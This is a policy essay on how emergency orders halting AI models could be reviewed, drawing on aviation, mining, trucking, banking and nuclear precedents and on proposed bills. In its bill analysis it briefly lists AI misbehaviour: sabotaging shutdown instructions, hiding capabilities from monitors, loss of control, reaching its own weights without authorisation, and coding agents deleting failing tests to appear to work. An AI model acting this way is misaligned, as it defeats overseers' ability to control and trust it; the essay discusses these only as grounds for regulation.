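| Carrow had already replaced the gauge, and the witnesses disagree | Full hearing, by day 30 | Full hearing, no date | Possibly the interim ruling, from the second week |
| The gauge was another company's | Full hearing, by day 30, unless the FAA withdraws the order | Motion, about day 15, then the Commission | Interim ruling, from the second week |
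| Carrow fixed the fault after the order | Petition, day 7 | Probably only if the staff relax the order | Probably only if MSHA ends the order |

The day 30 entries are optimistic. If the FAA loses, it can keep its order in force by appealing to the full Board, which has until day 60 to decide.

In the last row, the quickest remedy in two of the three columns is for the agency to look again. At M-Class's mine, the inspector let work resume after two and a half hours, sooner than a judge could have reviewed the order. A statute on AI halts should therefore allow a developer that has fixed the fault to ask the regulator to retest the model, and to go to the reviewer if the regulator refuses or doesn't answer.

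### Ten days for a trucking company

Two other federal deadlines help to show whether speed requires these sacrifices. Section 521(b)(5) of Title 49 of the U.S. Code covers commercial trucks and buses. When violations pose an "imminent hazard", meaning a condition that substantially increases the likelihood of serious injury or death unless it stops immediately, the government must take the vehicle or driver off the road or order the company to stop all or part of its operations. The order may restrict the company no more than the hazard requires. The statute provides for a formal review that "shall occur not later than 10 days after issuance".

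The Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA) issued one of these orders to DND International, a small trucking company in Naperville, Illinois. According to Justia's *DND International, Inc. v. Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration* (2016), one of DND's drivers hit vehicles stopped on an unlit highway on January 27, 2014, killing a toll authority employee. FMCSA investigated the whole company for two months and found a few violations of driving-hour rules. On March 21 it gave DND a "conditional" safety rating and let it keep operating, according to Midpage's *DND International, Inc. v. Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration* (2016). Eleven days later it ordered every DND truck to stop within eight hours.

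DND petitioned on April 4. The hearing opened on April 10, and on April 16, day 15, administrative law judge Richard Goodwin cancelled the order. FleetOwner's *DOT judge reverses FMCSA's shutdown of DND International* (2014) reports that testimony from the field administrator who had signed the order "contradicted most of the allegations" in it. Goodwin held that the agency had the burden of proof and had not shown an imminent hazard. He added that even if there had been one, the order went further than was needed to remove it. A judge who assumed the order's facts were true would have missed the lack of proof, and one who read only affidavits might have missed it too.

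The agency appealed. According to FleetOwner's *FMCSA appeals judge's reversal on DND shutdown* (2014), it argued that Goodwin should have deferred to a senior safety official and should not have counted DND's past repairs and promises in the company's favour. It also called the 67-page decision "rushed". But six months later FMCSA's own assistant administrator, who had no ten-day limit, agreed that the order should not stand, the same result that the two-week review with live witnesses had reached.

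This is one case, and driving logs are easier to check than an evaluation of an AI model. Even fifteen days was too long for a company as fragile as DND. Truckinginfo's *Judge Overrules FMCSA Shut Down Order of Carrier* reports its lawyer's statement that DND lost all its drivers after the order. The halt apparently put the company out of business.

The meaning of the ten-day limit was disputed. Goodwin read the statute as requiring the review to be complete by day 10, and thought that missing the date was enough reason to cancel the order. FMCSA has said in one of its own orders that the review must begin within ten days of the petition but may run longer. Under that reading, a company that petitioned on the tenth day could wait until day 20 for a hearing to start. The assistant administrator rejected Goodwin's reading, and DND took the question to a federal appeals court. In December 2016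 the court dismissed the case without answering the question, because DND had already got the order cancelled. The statute's phrase "review shall occur" was poorly chosen. A drafter who wants a ruling by a certain day should say that the reviewer must decide by then.

### Ten days for a bank, and no deadline for the judge

Banking law also sets a ten-day deadline, but it applies only to the recipient of the order. A regulator that has filed charges against a bank can issue a temporary order that takes effect on service. FDIC (2024) reserves such orders for "the most severe situations". Under section 1818(c) of Title 12, as printed in the Federal Reserve's *Termination of Status as Insured Depository Institution*, the bank has ten days to ask a federal district court to suspend or limit the order. The statute sets no deadline for the court. The full hearing before the agency normally starts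 30 to 60 days after the charges, so it can begin before the court has ruled.

That nearly happened to Edgebrook Bank in Chicago. On March 19, 2015, the FDIC barred it from making almost any loan without permission and told it to restate its accounts, with an extra $1,956,000 set aside for bad loans. The bank disputed the accounting and warned that on the regulators' figures it could be in receivership by early May, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois' *Edgebrook Bank v. Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation*. Judge Gottschall ruled on April 28, 40 days after the FDIC's order. In *Memorandum Opinion and Order*, she found that the FDIC's evidence had supported the order when it was issued, and left the bank's challenges to that evidence for the full hearing. She wanted to hear oral argument before ruling on the accounting dispute. Ten days later the bank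 was in receivership, according to IDFPR's *Enforcement Actions* (2015).

Other banking cases took longer. The FDIC issued an order against Advanta Bank on December 17, 2009, and the court heard argument on January 20, according to Cetient. The judge set the order aside on February 16, 61 days after it was issued, because he thought the FDIC had exceeded its authority. American Banker's *FDIC Gets Stay from Court vs. Advanta* reports that an appeals court then suspended his ruling. In another case, an order of November 2002 required Lenz, the chairman of a failed bank, to put up at least $34 million in security. He waited 105 days for a ruling on whether to suspend the order, and the judge refused, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Connecticut (2004).

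Despite these waits, the courts did not look more deeply at the facts. They ask whether the order had a factual and legal basis when the agency issued it, and the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit (1992) accepted a review without discovery or an evidentiary hearing. Edgebrook argued that the FDIC was relying on stale information and ignoring recent improvements, much as Carrow would with its new gauge, but the argument failed. Bankers therefore give up some of the same things as pilots and still wait for weeks or months. However, they do get a judge from outside the executive branch, who can rule that an agency has misread its powers.

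The trucking judge in DND tested the facts and finished in fifteen days, while the banking judges mostly did not test them and took at least forty. This is some evidence that a reviewer can be fast and still test the facts, though the three court cases are not a fair sample, since easy disputes may settle without an opinion.

### A fixed date or "expeditiously"

The deadline seems to explain much of the difference. Goodwin had a date to aim for and, on his own reading, missed it by only five days. The recipient of an immediately effective order bears nearly all the harm from delay, so without a deadline nobody else has much reason to hurry. Without one, a case can also go without an interim ruling, as Pattison Sand's did. With a fixed date, a company at least knows how many weeks of wages it has to pay.

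The argument for requiring review "expeditiously" rather than by a fixed deadline is that a deadline doesn't supply more judges or better evidence. The aviation board meets its five-day deadline by refusing to hear the facts, and a longer limit might have given pilots a more useful ruling. Checking whether the regulator named the right company takes an hour, but an argument about loan reserves or rock mechanics may take weeks. A rushed reviewer may just leave the order in force, as Justice Stevens warned in *Mallen*. Gottschall could ask for oral argument on the one provision that troubled her because no statute required her to rule that Friday.

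On this evidence, the fixed date is better for interim review, but five days is too short for a reviewer to examine disputed facts. Ten to fifteen days was enough for live testimony about a trucking company, and a judge heard Pattison's witnesses on day 9. A reviewer in an AI case could establish within days that the evaluators tested the wrong model, or that the developer has since withdrawn the feature that caused the alarm, but AI cases will sometimes be harder. For disputes about what a valid test result means, the legislature should find out how long a retest takes before it sets a deadline.

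## What review the current proposals for AI halt orders provide

Members of Congress have proposed several ways for the federal government to halt an AI model, but none had become law by early December 2026. Two House bills from July have detailed review clauses. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), which Representative Ted Lieu sponsored, would give the power to the Secretary of Homeland Security. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan led, would give it to the Secretary of Commerce.

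The U.S. House of Representatives received both bills on July 23, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists the FRONTIER Act as pending in committee. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported on September 17 that none of the 11 AI bills approved in committee had reached the House floor. Bills that this Congress does not pass die when it ends in early January 2027, so sponsors who reintroduce them can rewrite the review clauses.

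The table compares the July texts.

| | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trigger | A serious incident has happened outside testing | A present or impending risk of at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage |
| Who orders the halt | Secretary of Homeland Security | Secretary of Commerce |
| What the order can stop | Running the model and giving people access to it | Training, release and internal use |
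| First review | Petition to the same Secretary within 48 hours | Hearing before the same Secretary or a designee, if the developer applies within 10 days |
| Deadline for the ruling | 5 days after the petition | 30 days after the application |
| Burden of persuasion | Not specified | On the Secretary, who must show "adequate evidence" |
| Court | D.C. Circuit, on a petition within 60 days of the order | Federal district court in Washington, normally only after a final order |
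| Duration | No end date | Up to 45 days, then 90 days, renewable |
| Maximum fine for disobeying | $20 million a day | $10 million a day |

### Aviation's numbers with a different reviewer

The AI Kill Switch Act has the same three time limits as the aviation procedure: two days to petition, five days for an answer and sixty days for the final stage. But in aviation a judge at a separate agency makes the five-day ruling, while under the Act the Secretary both orders the halt and reconsiders it through the same subordinate, the director of the federal cybersecurity agency CISA.

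Reconsideration by the Secretary can still catch some errors. If the staff blamed the wrong company's model, the Secretary has good reason to withdraw the order before the mistake becomes public. Reconsideration is much less likely to help when the company disputes how the Secretary's own staff interpreted ambiguous logs.

The sixty-day limits are even less alike. The aviation board must finish the case within sixty days, whereas Lieu's bill gives the company sixty days to petition a court and doesn't require a decision from anyone by then.

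On paper the bill is faster than the aviation procedure, because nothing in it excludes weekends. A company that received an order at five o'clock on a Friday would have to petition by five on Sunday, and the Secretary would have to answer by the next Friday. A pilot in the same position might wait eleven days for a ruling. The 48 hours to petition run from the order, not from its receipt, so a company that finds the order late has less time.

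The company would have to prepare its full case that weekend, because the petition is its only guaranteed chance to present it to the agency. The bill provides no hearing on the order and no right to see the Secretary's evidence. If the Secretary does not answer, the petition counts as refused and the order stays in force. Filing the petition does not suspend the order, although the bill does not forbid a court to suspend it.

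*Hodel* offers some support for this arrangement, because the Supreme Court accepted a ruling within five days by the same department that had closed the mine. But Lieu's bill has no equivalent of the mining statute's 30-day expiry or its formal hearing on the merits.

The only hearing the bill provides is one the Secretary must offer before fining a company for disobeying an order. A company could therefore get a hearing if it kept its model running, but not if it obeyed. A developer would have a decent argument under *Barchi* that this is unconstitutional. The government would reply that the appeals court provides the hearing, but that reply is weak if the dispute is about what the model did and the court has only the Secretary's papers.

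The bill also has no procedure for ending a halt. If a company fixes the fault on the tenth day, its time to petition will have run out a week earlier, and nothing requires the Secretary to reconsider the order. The company would have to persuade the Secretary to lift the halt, or ask a court to review an order that may have been correct when the Secretary issued it.

Two provisions do help the company that receives the order. The order must be proportionate to the incident, so the company can argue that it is disproportionate even if it admits that the incident happened. The company must also preserve the model's weights (the numbers produced by training that make the model work) and its telemetry (the records of its operation). A halt under this bill therefore should not destroy the model or the evidence about it, unlike the transfer of material that the NRC ordered Joseph Fisher to make.

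A narrower order may also be technically feasible. The Secretary must consider requiring companies to build in milder controls than a full shutdown, such as slowing a model down, disabling one capability, or moving work that depends on the model to an earlier version. A company that already has such controls can propose one in its petition.

### An incident in use, or a bad test result

Under Lieu's bill the Secretary cannot order a halt just because a model might do harm. A "covered incident" must already have occurred, which means one of the following:

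- sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut the system down;
- unintended conduct by the system that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage;
- concealment by the system of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- a loss of control, in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

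None of these events counts if it happens during structured testing. An evaluation in which a model gave usable instructions for making a pathogen would therefore not support an order, however reliable the result. The reviewer would avoid the hardest kind of dispute, which is about what a test implies for the real world, but the government would have to wait until one of these events happened in actual use.

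It is usually easy to establish whether ten people died, but it may be harder to establish whether a system pursued an unintended goal. AI coding agents sometimes delete a failing test so that a program appears to work, and a literal reading of the bill could count that as a loss of control. The bill's examples are mostly graver, such as a system that subverts its monitoring or gains unauthorised access to its own weights. They suggest that the drafters meant something worse than deleting a test, but the word "including" comes before the list, so the examples do not settle whether the lesser behaviour counts. A company that received an order on this ground would have two days to argue that it does not.

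### Whether the Kill Switch Act reaches training

As written, the bill mostly does not cover models that are still in training. It covers a company only if it operates a qualifying AI system, offers that system to outside customers and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. The system must also have taken more than $100 million worth of computing power to develop. A model still in training has no customers or revenue, and a finished model that the developer uses only in-house has no outside customers.

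The revenue test might exclude some new releases. If the law counts each model separately, a model that goes on sale in March 2027 cannot qualify until 2028, because it earned nothing in 2026. Counting all of a company's qualifying systems together would make more sense, but the wording allows both readings, and a company fighting an order would surely raise the point.

The Secretary could try to apply the law to training in two ways. The first is through an order, which may require any proportionate action, including the shutdown measures that the law lists as examples. After an incident with a released model, the Secretary might order the company to stop training its successor, but a court could well reject this because every listed measure concerns running a model or access to it. The second and more promising way is by rule. The Secretary must update the definitions of the companies and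 technology that the law covers within 90 days of enactment and every year after that, and could try to include training in an update. A legislature that wants to halt training should provide for that in the law itself rather than leave it to a later rule.

### One hearing within forty days

The FRONTIER Act explicitly covers training. According to the Office of Congresswoman Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), it applies to any developer, even one with no revenue, that has started to train a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The danger must be a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to mass casualties or a billion dollars in property damage in a single incident. That incident must involve the model helping with weapons, committing certain crimes while acting without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

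Because the Secretary of Commerce can act on a prediction, a test result may be enough to justify a halt order. The developer also has some useful defences. For example, help with a weapon counts only if it is not otherwise publicly available, so a developer accused over the pathogen instructions could answer that they appear in a textbook.

The Secretary can first halt a model with a provisional order, based on a preliminary determination. Normally the developer gets notice and a chance to fix the problem beforehand, but the Secretary can skip this step if the danger is too imminent, and must then explain why in writing. The provisional order takes effect on service and lasts at most 45 days. To keep the halt in place, the Secretary must make a full written finding and issue a final order, which lasts 90 days. Together, the two orders could halt a model for 135 days before the Secretary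 had to make a new finding to renew the halt.

The developer can apply for a hearing within ten days of service, and the Secretary must hold it and decide within 30 days of receiving the application. The FRONTIER Act also ends the provisional order seven days after that decision, if that date falls before day 45. The table shows the latest possible dates if the Secretary issues no final order.

| Day the developer applies | Secretary's decision due | Provisional order ends |
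| --- | --- | --- |
| Day 1 | Day 31 | Day 38 |
| Day 5 | Day 35 | Day 42 |
| Day 10 | Day 40 | Day 45 |
| Never | None | Day 45 |

Applying on the first day can thus shorten the halt by a week. The seven-day rule probably exists to keep a provisional halt from lasting long after its review, but it also gives the Secretary a reason to rule late. A decision on day 12 would end the order on day 19 unless a final order replaced it. The final order needs a written finding and, if the department has published relevant test methods, a technical assessment that applies them. A Secretary who decides early has one week to finish that work, while one who uses all 30 days has more than a month from the application.

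Missing the deadline altogether is worse for the Secretary. No final order can be issued until the Secretary decides the application, and the Secretary cannot issue another provisional order on the same facts. If the application goes unanswered, the halt stays in force for several weeks, until the provisional order ends on day 45.

The bill is less clear about what happens when a developer wins, though one added sentence could remove the doubt. A hearing can set the provisional order aside, but the bill does not require this when the evidence is inadequate. A final order can follow once the Secretary has made the finding and granted or denied the application, provided the provisional order is still in effect. A developer should ask for a ruling that sets the provisional order aside immediately, because the Secretary would then have nothing to convert into a final order.

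### A nuclear standard at the only hearing

The NRC also applies the "adequate evidence" standard to motions against immediate effectiveness, but the developer would have two advantages over a nuclear licensee. It would not have to produce evidence first, and the Secretary would have to hand over all the information behind the order. The nuclear industry asked for something similar in 2015 and did not get it. From the Secretary's information, a developer might learn that the evaluators had tested an earlier version of its model, a mistake it could not have guessed from the order.

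However, the NRC applies this standard only in interim review and a higher one at the full hearing. The FRONTIER Act has no second hearing. After the provisional stage, the Secretary alone makes the final finding, and the district court can overturn it only if it is arbitrary, an abuse of discretion or otherwise unlawful. If "adequate evidence" means what it does in nuclear regulation, the developer could complete the whole process without anyone outside the department deciding whether the government is probably right.

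A provisional order does not need a technical assessment, so the department might finish one after the hearing and base the final order on it. The developer would then have no chance to respond to the assessment before the final order took effect. Ideally, the Secretary would have to disclose any new evidence and allow a few days for a reply.

The hearing officer is another weak point. The Secretary may designate one, and the hearing provision does not require the officer to be an administrative law judge or to have technical training. As in Lieu's bill, the decision stays within the department that ordered the halt.

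An outside assessor could supply some of the missing independence. The bill requires developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years to retain a licensed verification organisation. If that organisation finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Secretary within 72 hours. An order that followed such a referral would have some of the outside support that the grand jury's indictment gave the FDIC in *Mallen*. The department can also require an extra assessment to reproduce an earlier finding, which would be useful in the weeks before a hearing.

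But the Secretary can issue an order without any referral, and smaller developers have no such assessor. Even the largest developers would have up to a year to hire one after the department licensed the first organisation able to do the work. In early cases, government staff might be the only people who had examined the model.

### Asking the Secretary to lift the order

A developer that wants a faster answer can apply for rescission, the bill's term for lifting the order. It can apply as early as the day it receives a provisional order. The Secretary must grant or deny the application within 14 days, less than half the time allowed for the hearing.

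The grounds for lifting an order are broad. Every order must state the conditions for lifting it and, where a fix is possible, describe the fix. The Secretary must lift the order once the developer meets those conditions, or if the model would not present an imminent catastrophic risk without the order. The second ground seems to cover both a model that the developer has repaired and one that was never dangerous. In the example of the wrong model, the developer could apply on day 1 and get an answer by day 15, about two weeks before the latest date for a hearing decision.

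An application for rescission is the closest thing in the bill to interim review, but it lacks some of the hearing's protections. The bill gives the developer no right to see the evidence before applying and does not assign a burden of persuasion. The Secretary need only explain a refusal in writing. A developer that applies on day 1 with little support takes a risk, because the Secretary can summarily reject a second application that contains nothing substantially new. It may be better to apply for the hearing first, get the file, and use it to ask for rescission. The bill sets no deadline for the department to hand over the file, and it should.

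Still, asking whether the danger exists now solves two problems that arose under the older procedures. Carrow's replacement gauge would count. A laboratory's withdrawal of its test result, which is analogous to the dropped charges in *Gilbert v. Homar*, would also count.

The remedy can also be partial. An order may restrict particular users, purposes or ways of reaching the model, and the Secretary must lift any part that is no longer needed. A developer whose model is dangerous only with internet access could ask to keep an isolated copy running. It could use the same provision to request supervised tests, but the request might be refused. Pattison Sand's experts were refused entry to the mine in a similar situation.

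This flexibility matters because an order covers more than the halted model and its developer. Unless the Secretary provides otherwise, it also applies to modified versions of the model and any later model trained in substantial part on its outputs, so a halt on one model could hold up its successor. The order also binds the developer's affiliates and anyone who knowingly helps the developer carry on the forbidden activity, which might include a cloud company, but only the developer can apply for a hearing.

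### Forty-five days without a court

Courts cannot review or suspend a provisional order before the Secretary issues a final one. If the Secretary used all the available time, the developer could not go to court until day 45. Filing the case would not automatically suspend the order. The judge would then have ten days to set a schedule, so the developer might not know until day 55 when the case would be heard. A pilot, by comparison, would have the aviation board's final decision by day 60.

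If the Secretary lets the provisional order lapse without issuing a final one, ordinary court review never becomes available. The developer could spend six weeks under a halt based on a mistake and be unable to challenge it in court. Its position would be much like that of M-Class Mining, whose order ended before a court could settle whether MSHA had been wrong.

The public might not find out about a provisional order either, because the department must publish only final orders. But Congress would receive a copy of every order within three days, and a report every six months on each order and the outcome of each hearing. That is more information than anyone seems to publish about aviation petitions or nuclear motions.

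The bill makes an exception for claims that section 8 itself, or the Secretary's structure or authority, violates the Constitution. A developer could use it to challenge the ban on early court review. The exception less clearly covers a developer that accepts the law but argues that a particular order restrains its speech. The drafters should decide whether that claim should have to wait 45 days.

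Section 8 would protect developers from halts imposed outside its procedure. It would be the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer facing any other restriction on that ground could sue immediately. No other law could authorise such a restriction unless it expressly referred to section 8, and the Kill Switch Act does not. If Congress passed both bills unchanged, a Homeland Security order might first lead to a dispute about which department was allowed to act.

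### The bills of December 2026

The July text is no longer Trahan's latest proposal. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes a revised FRONTIER Act and two newer bills, the SAFE AI Act and the MONITOR Act. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, establish evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws, whereas the July version would have displaced some of them. Obernolte, a Republican, is not formally a sponsor of the revised bill. The article compares the bills' blocking powers but does not discuss appeals. The sponsors may have changed the 45-day limit or the hearing clause, so anyone borrowing either should cite the July text by date.

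Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3, according to Targeted News Service. It would require developers to get the government's approval before releasing an advanced model. Under a licensing system, the government can keep a new model off the market by withholding approval, so it does not need a halt order to do so. The developer would care most about how long the regulator may take and what happens if it never answers.

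The emergency procedures for pilots and mines offer little help when a regulator refuses to approve a model before release, because they deal with stopping someone who is already operating. Nuclear licensing is a closer comparison, but the NRC now expects most contested hearings to take about a year, and by then a developer would probably have replaced the model. But if the regulator withdrew its approval of a released model, the developer would be in roughly the same position as a grounded pilot, and an interim ruling within days would make sense.

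Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy released the discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act on December 2, according to Targeted News Service. Two weeks earlier, Jacobs' office had promised "targeted emergency authority" against models that pose a serious and immediate danger, along with due process for developers (*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Beyer said at the time that the sponsors were still seeking comments from experts, so there may be time to influence how the bill handles review.

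Hashim and colleagues call the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before internal or external use, and models would have to meet federal safety standards. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency halts almost immediately after the bill became law, but most of the bill's other measures would take 18 months to start. For much of that time, a reviewer might have to judge a halt without settled standards or test results from evaluators who knew the model well. Early halts would probably be the hardest to review, so a drafter could provide for shorter orders or an outside expert until the standards take effect.

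Once in place, the evaluators would add knowledge, but they would not be independent, because they would work for the government that ordered the halt. The other two bills rely on outside verification organisations. A reviewer under the SAFE AI Act would therefore have good reason to want an opinion from a second laboratory.

The draft would also allow limits on how fast a developer's models gain capabilities, or on the resources used to build them. Disputes about these limits could be very technical. The developer and the regulator might agree on every test score but disagree about whether the scores show growth above the permitted rate. There is little reason to make the developer comply before a hearing unless exceeding the limit creates an immediate danger.

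California's report *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond* (November 2026) makes a distinction of this kind. A shutdown order would stay in force while a court reviewed it, but a developer could contest other corrective orders before they took effect. This seems a sensible way to reserve immediate effect for the cases that need it. The statute would have to define a shutdown carefully, though, because the definition would determine whether the recipient could be heard in time, as the definition of imminent danger does for mines. An order to remove a model's internet access leaves the model running, but it has the same effect as a shutdown on a customer whose product depends on that access.

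Other drafts may follow. In September, Senate negotiators were working on a bill that would let the government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

### Persuading a judge first

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, circulated a draft bill in Congress that would require the government to go to court before it could block a model's release or use. Politico published the draft in October. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the government could block a model when there is a foreseeable, imminent risk that a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls will cause more than $1 billion in damage, or kill or seriously injure more than 50 people.

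These thresholds are nearly the same as the FRONTIER Act's, and both proposals give outside evaluators 72 hours to report an imminent danger. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary can then sign an order, and the developer must stop the model on receiving it. Anthropic's draft would instead have the Commerce Department ask a judge to block the model (Neely 2026, *Anthropic drafted an AI safety bill with court-enforced release blocks*), and the developer could carry on until the judge agreed.

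There is a good case for requiring a judge's ruling before a halt order takes effect. A mistaken halt would do no damage if the judge spotted the mistake, the decision would come from someone outside the department that wanted the halt, and the developer would not need interim review. Neely credits Anthropic with proposing a test that a court can enforce, but notes that a company writing its own rules tends to choose a standard it can meet. He expects the definition of "imminent" and the burden of proof to matter more than the headline figures. A judge who required proof that an attack was days away would block far fewer models than one who accepted a credible test result.

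Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the draft is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make a dangerous release legally harder to stop than it is today. He also fears that passing it would use up Congress's willingness to act and so prevent a stronger law later. An Anthropic spokesperson told Politico that the draft represents a framework the company has promoted since June, and called its contents "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on". The statement defends the package in general but does not answer the objection about delay.

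The objection is serious. In the *Edgebrook* and *Advanta* bank cases, judges took 40 and 61 days to rule on orders that were already in force. If an AI halt had to wait that long for a judge's ruling, the public would bear the risk in the meantime. Courts can move much faster in an emergency, but the department would still have to prepare its evidence and find a judge who could understand it.

How much the delay matters depends on what the developer can do in the meantime. If the model is unreleased and the developer agrees to wait, a week in court adds little risk. If the developer already sells access to the model through its own servers, people can misuse it during that week, but a later order can still cut off access. The delay is most dangerous when the developer is about to publish the model's weights for anyone to download. It could do so before the judge ruled, and no order could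 then recall the copies.

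## Choosing who reviews an AI halt and on what evidence

The two July bills leave the first review of a halt to the department that ordered it, while Anthropic's draft would give it to a judge. Congress could also use a separate board, as it did for aviation and mining, or a standing panel of judges and technical experts. Any of these reviewers will need to prepare before an order arrives to be useful in the first week. Even if the statute requires a ruling in five days, a reviewer who has to apply for a security clearance after the order arrives will not meet that deadline.

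### Four possible reviewers

The agency that issued the order can start the review soonest. Its officials already have the file and the clearances needed to write the order, and they can withdraw it without a hearing. But a Secretary who has just told the public that a model is dangerous will find it embarrassing to reverse the decision on day 5. If Congress keeps the review inside the department, it should name in advance a deciding official who takes no part in investigations, and bar the staff who worked on the order from discussing the case with her privately.

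A separate board has less to defend, but it might have too few cases. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) puts the number of frontier labs at roughly five. A board that heard only AI halts could therefore go a year without a case. Its members would get out of practice, and Congress might cut its budget. The NTSB's judges avoid this problem because they hear ordinary aviation appeals between emergency cases. An AI board could avoid it by also hearing disputes about fines, audits or licences.

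A standing panel could copy the NRC's licensing boards, which combine legal and technical members. A technical member can read a training log herself and notice that an evaluator ran a test with the safeguards off. Experts with no stake in the result are hard to find, however. Many people who understand frontier models work for a developer or own shares in one, and an engineer at a rival company would gain from a halt. The roster therefore has to be long enough that three people remain after the conflict checks for each developer. An expert may also rely on knowledge that neither side has had a chance to answer, so the panel should raise its technical doubts with both sides before it rules.

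A federal judge is the hardest of the four to pressure and doesn't need a security clearance. But she has probably never read an evaluation log, and the judges in the bank cases took weeks to rule. A court could move faster with a duty judge for AI halts, cleared clerks and a technical adviser on call. Judges on the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which approves national security wiretaps, already take week-long turns on duty in Washington.

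Someone also has to arrange access to the evidence, either through a secure room with copies of the developer's logs or through read-only accounts on its systems. Khan warns that the clearances and data-sharing arrangements needed to use classified knowledge in model evaluations do not yet exist in usable form. Running a practice case before the first real one would be sensible.

Reviewers on the roster must also be available during a government shutdown. FMSHRC's *FY 2026 Lapse in Appropriations Contingency Plan* (2026) would send home 48 of the mine review commission's 55 employees. When funding lapsed that February, FMSHRC's *Lapse in Appropriations* (2026) limited the commission's work to mine emergencies and to disputes where delay would seriously threaten life or property, and gave one person's email address as the contact. A developer might struggle to qualify under such a rule. The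 halt has already contained the danger, so the developer would have to argue that its own losses count as a threat to property. A statute should provide that review of AI halts continues during a shutdown.

### What *Trump v. Slaughter* did to independent boards

On June 29, 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court made it much harder for Congress to guarantee a board's independence. In *Trump v. Slaughter*, it held 6–3 that the President can dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer protection law, without showing cause. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), Chief Justice Roberts wrote that the Constitution gives all executive power to the President, who must therefore be able to remove any officer who uses it. The Court overruled *Humphrey's Executor v. United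 States*, the 1935 decision that had let Congress protect the members of such commissions.

The ruling matters for review boards because the Court treats deciding cases inside an agency as executive power. A board that only hears appeals from another agency's orders can still argue that it differs from the FTC, which also writes rules and sues companies. The justices decided only the FTC's case, but the Congressional Research Service thinks the President can now probably remove members of dozens of commissions without cause. The Regulatory Review's *The End of NRC Independence and the Future of Nuclear Safety* (2026) flatly calls the NRC a "normal" executive agency under direct presidential control.

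The Court did not settle whether Congress can protect officers who work under a department head from dismissal, and it left open the position of specialised tribunals such as the Tax Court. The ruling may also affect administrative law judges. In *Trump v. Cook*, decided the same day, the Court upheld protection for the Federal Reserve's governors because of the Federal Reserve's distinct history, which a new AI board could not claim. According to Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026), Roberts also cited the Article III courts, the ordinary federal courts whose judges serve for life, as offices without executive power. Those courts are the only safe choice for a drafter who wants a reviewer the President cannot dismiss. A tribunal modelled on the Tax Court might also qualify, but a losing party would soon challenge it.

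The President is unlikely to dismiss a reviewer in the middle of a five-day case, but the reviewer might feel pressure to uphold a halt that the White House had announced, or to lift one against a company it favoured, because she knows she could lose her job afterwards. There was a hint of such pressure at the NRC even before *Slaughter*. Camacho, Portuondo and Behr (2025), in *Takeaways from the big Senate NRC hearing*, report that the NRC's chairman confirmed a meeting at which an Energy Department lawyer said the NRC would be expected to "rubber-stamp" reactors that the Energy or Defense Department had approved. That meeting concerned licensing, and the chairman's confirmation doesn't show that the NRC complied.

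Congress can still make interference harder to hide. The Congressional Research Service points out that the Supreme Court has never questioned general procedural rules for agencies, so a statute could assign cases by rotation, require written reasons and forbid private contact about a pending case. It also lists quorum requirements as an option, because the Senate could then stop a commission from acting by refusing to confirm new members. That would backfire in a body that reviews halts, because a board without a quorum could not lift a mistaken order.

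### What a five-day deadline is worth without a quorum

The NTSB needs three of its five members to act. Ryan (2026) reports in *NTSB Vice Chairman Graham Retiring* that the White House removed Alvin Brown in May 2025 and Todd Inman in March 2026, and that Michael Graham's retirement on October 2 would leave three members unless someone else joined first. According to Funk (2026) in *White House says NTSB member Todd Inman fired over alleged misconduct*, the White House said it had fired Inman over reports of drinking on the job and harassing staff, which he denied. With three members, the Board would be unable to act if one more resigned.

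If the Board lacked a quorum, a pilot would still get the five-day ruling, because one administrative law judge makes it and nobody can appeal it. The sixty-day decision could be delayed, however. If the FAA appealed, a pilot who won at the hearing would stay grounded until the Board had enough members to rule.

The NRC also needs three of its five members for a quorum. President Trump removed Christopher Hanson in June 2025, and Annie Caputo's resignation on August 1 left the Commission at that minimum until December, according to Morgan Lewis' *With a New Chair and Full Commission, NRC Enters 2026* (2026). It then returned to five. Losing the quorum would hurt nuclear licensees badly, because even one that wins its motion remains bound by the order until the Commission acts. The agency plans for some gaps, but none of its measures can supply a missing vote. Wright (2025), *Delegation of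 Authorities*, passed some of the chairman's powers to the longest-serving commissioner in case the chairman's term ended before the President named a successor. The internal procedures in NRC (2026) have one appendix on tied votes and another on cases with little time for review.

The mine review commission looked even worse off. Bloomberg Government's *Mine-Safety Agency Shakeup Will Bring Backlog to Review Process* (2026) reports that in May the administration fired commissioner Moshe Marvit, closed the Pittsburgh office and dismissed dozens of staff, including an administrative law judge. The law lets the President remove a commissioner for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, and Barab (2026) notes that the White House alleged none of these. The terms of two of the remaining three commissioners were due to end in August, which would leave only the chair. One commissioner is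 too few for a quorum, which Barab puts at three and North American Mining's *Fun and games at the Federal Mine Safety and Health Review Commission* puts at two.

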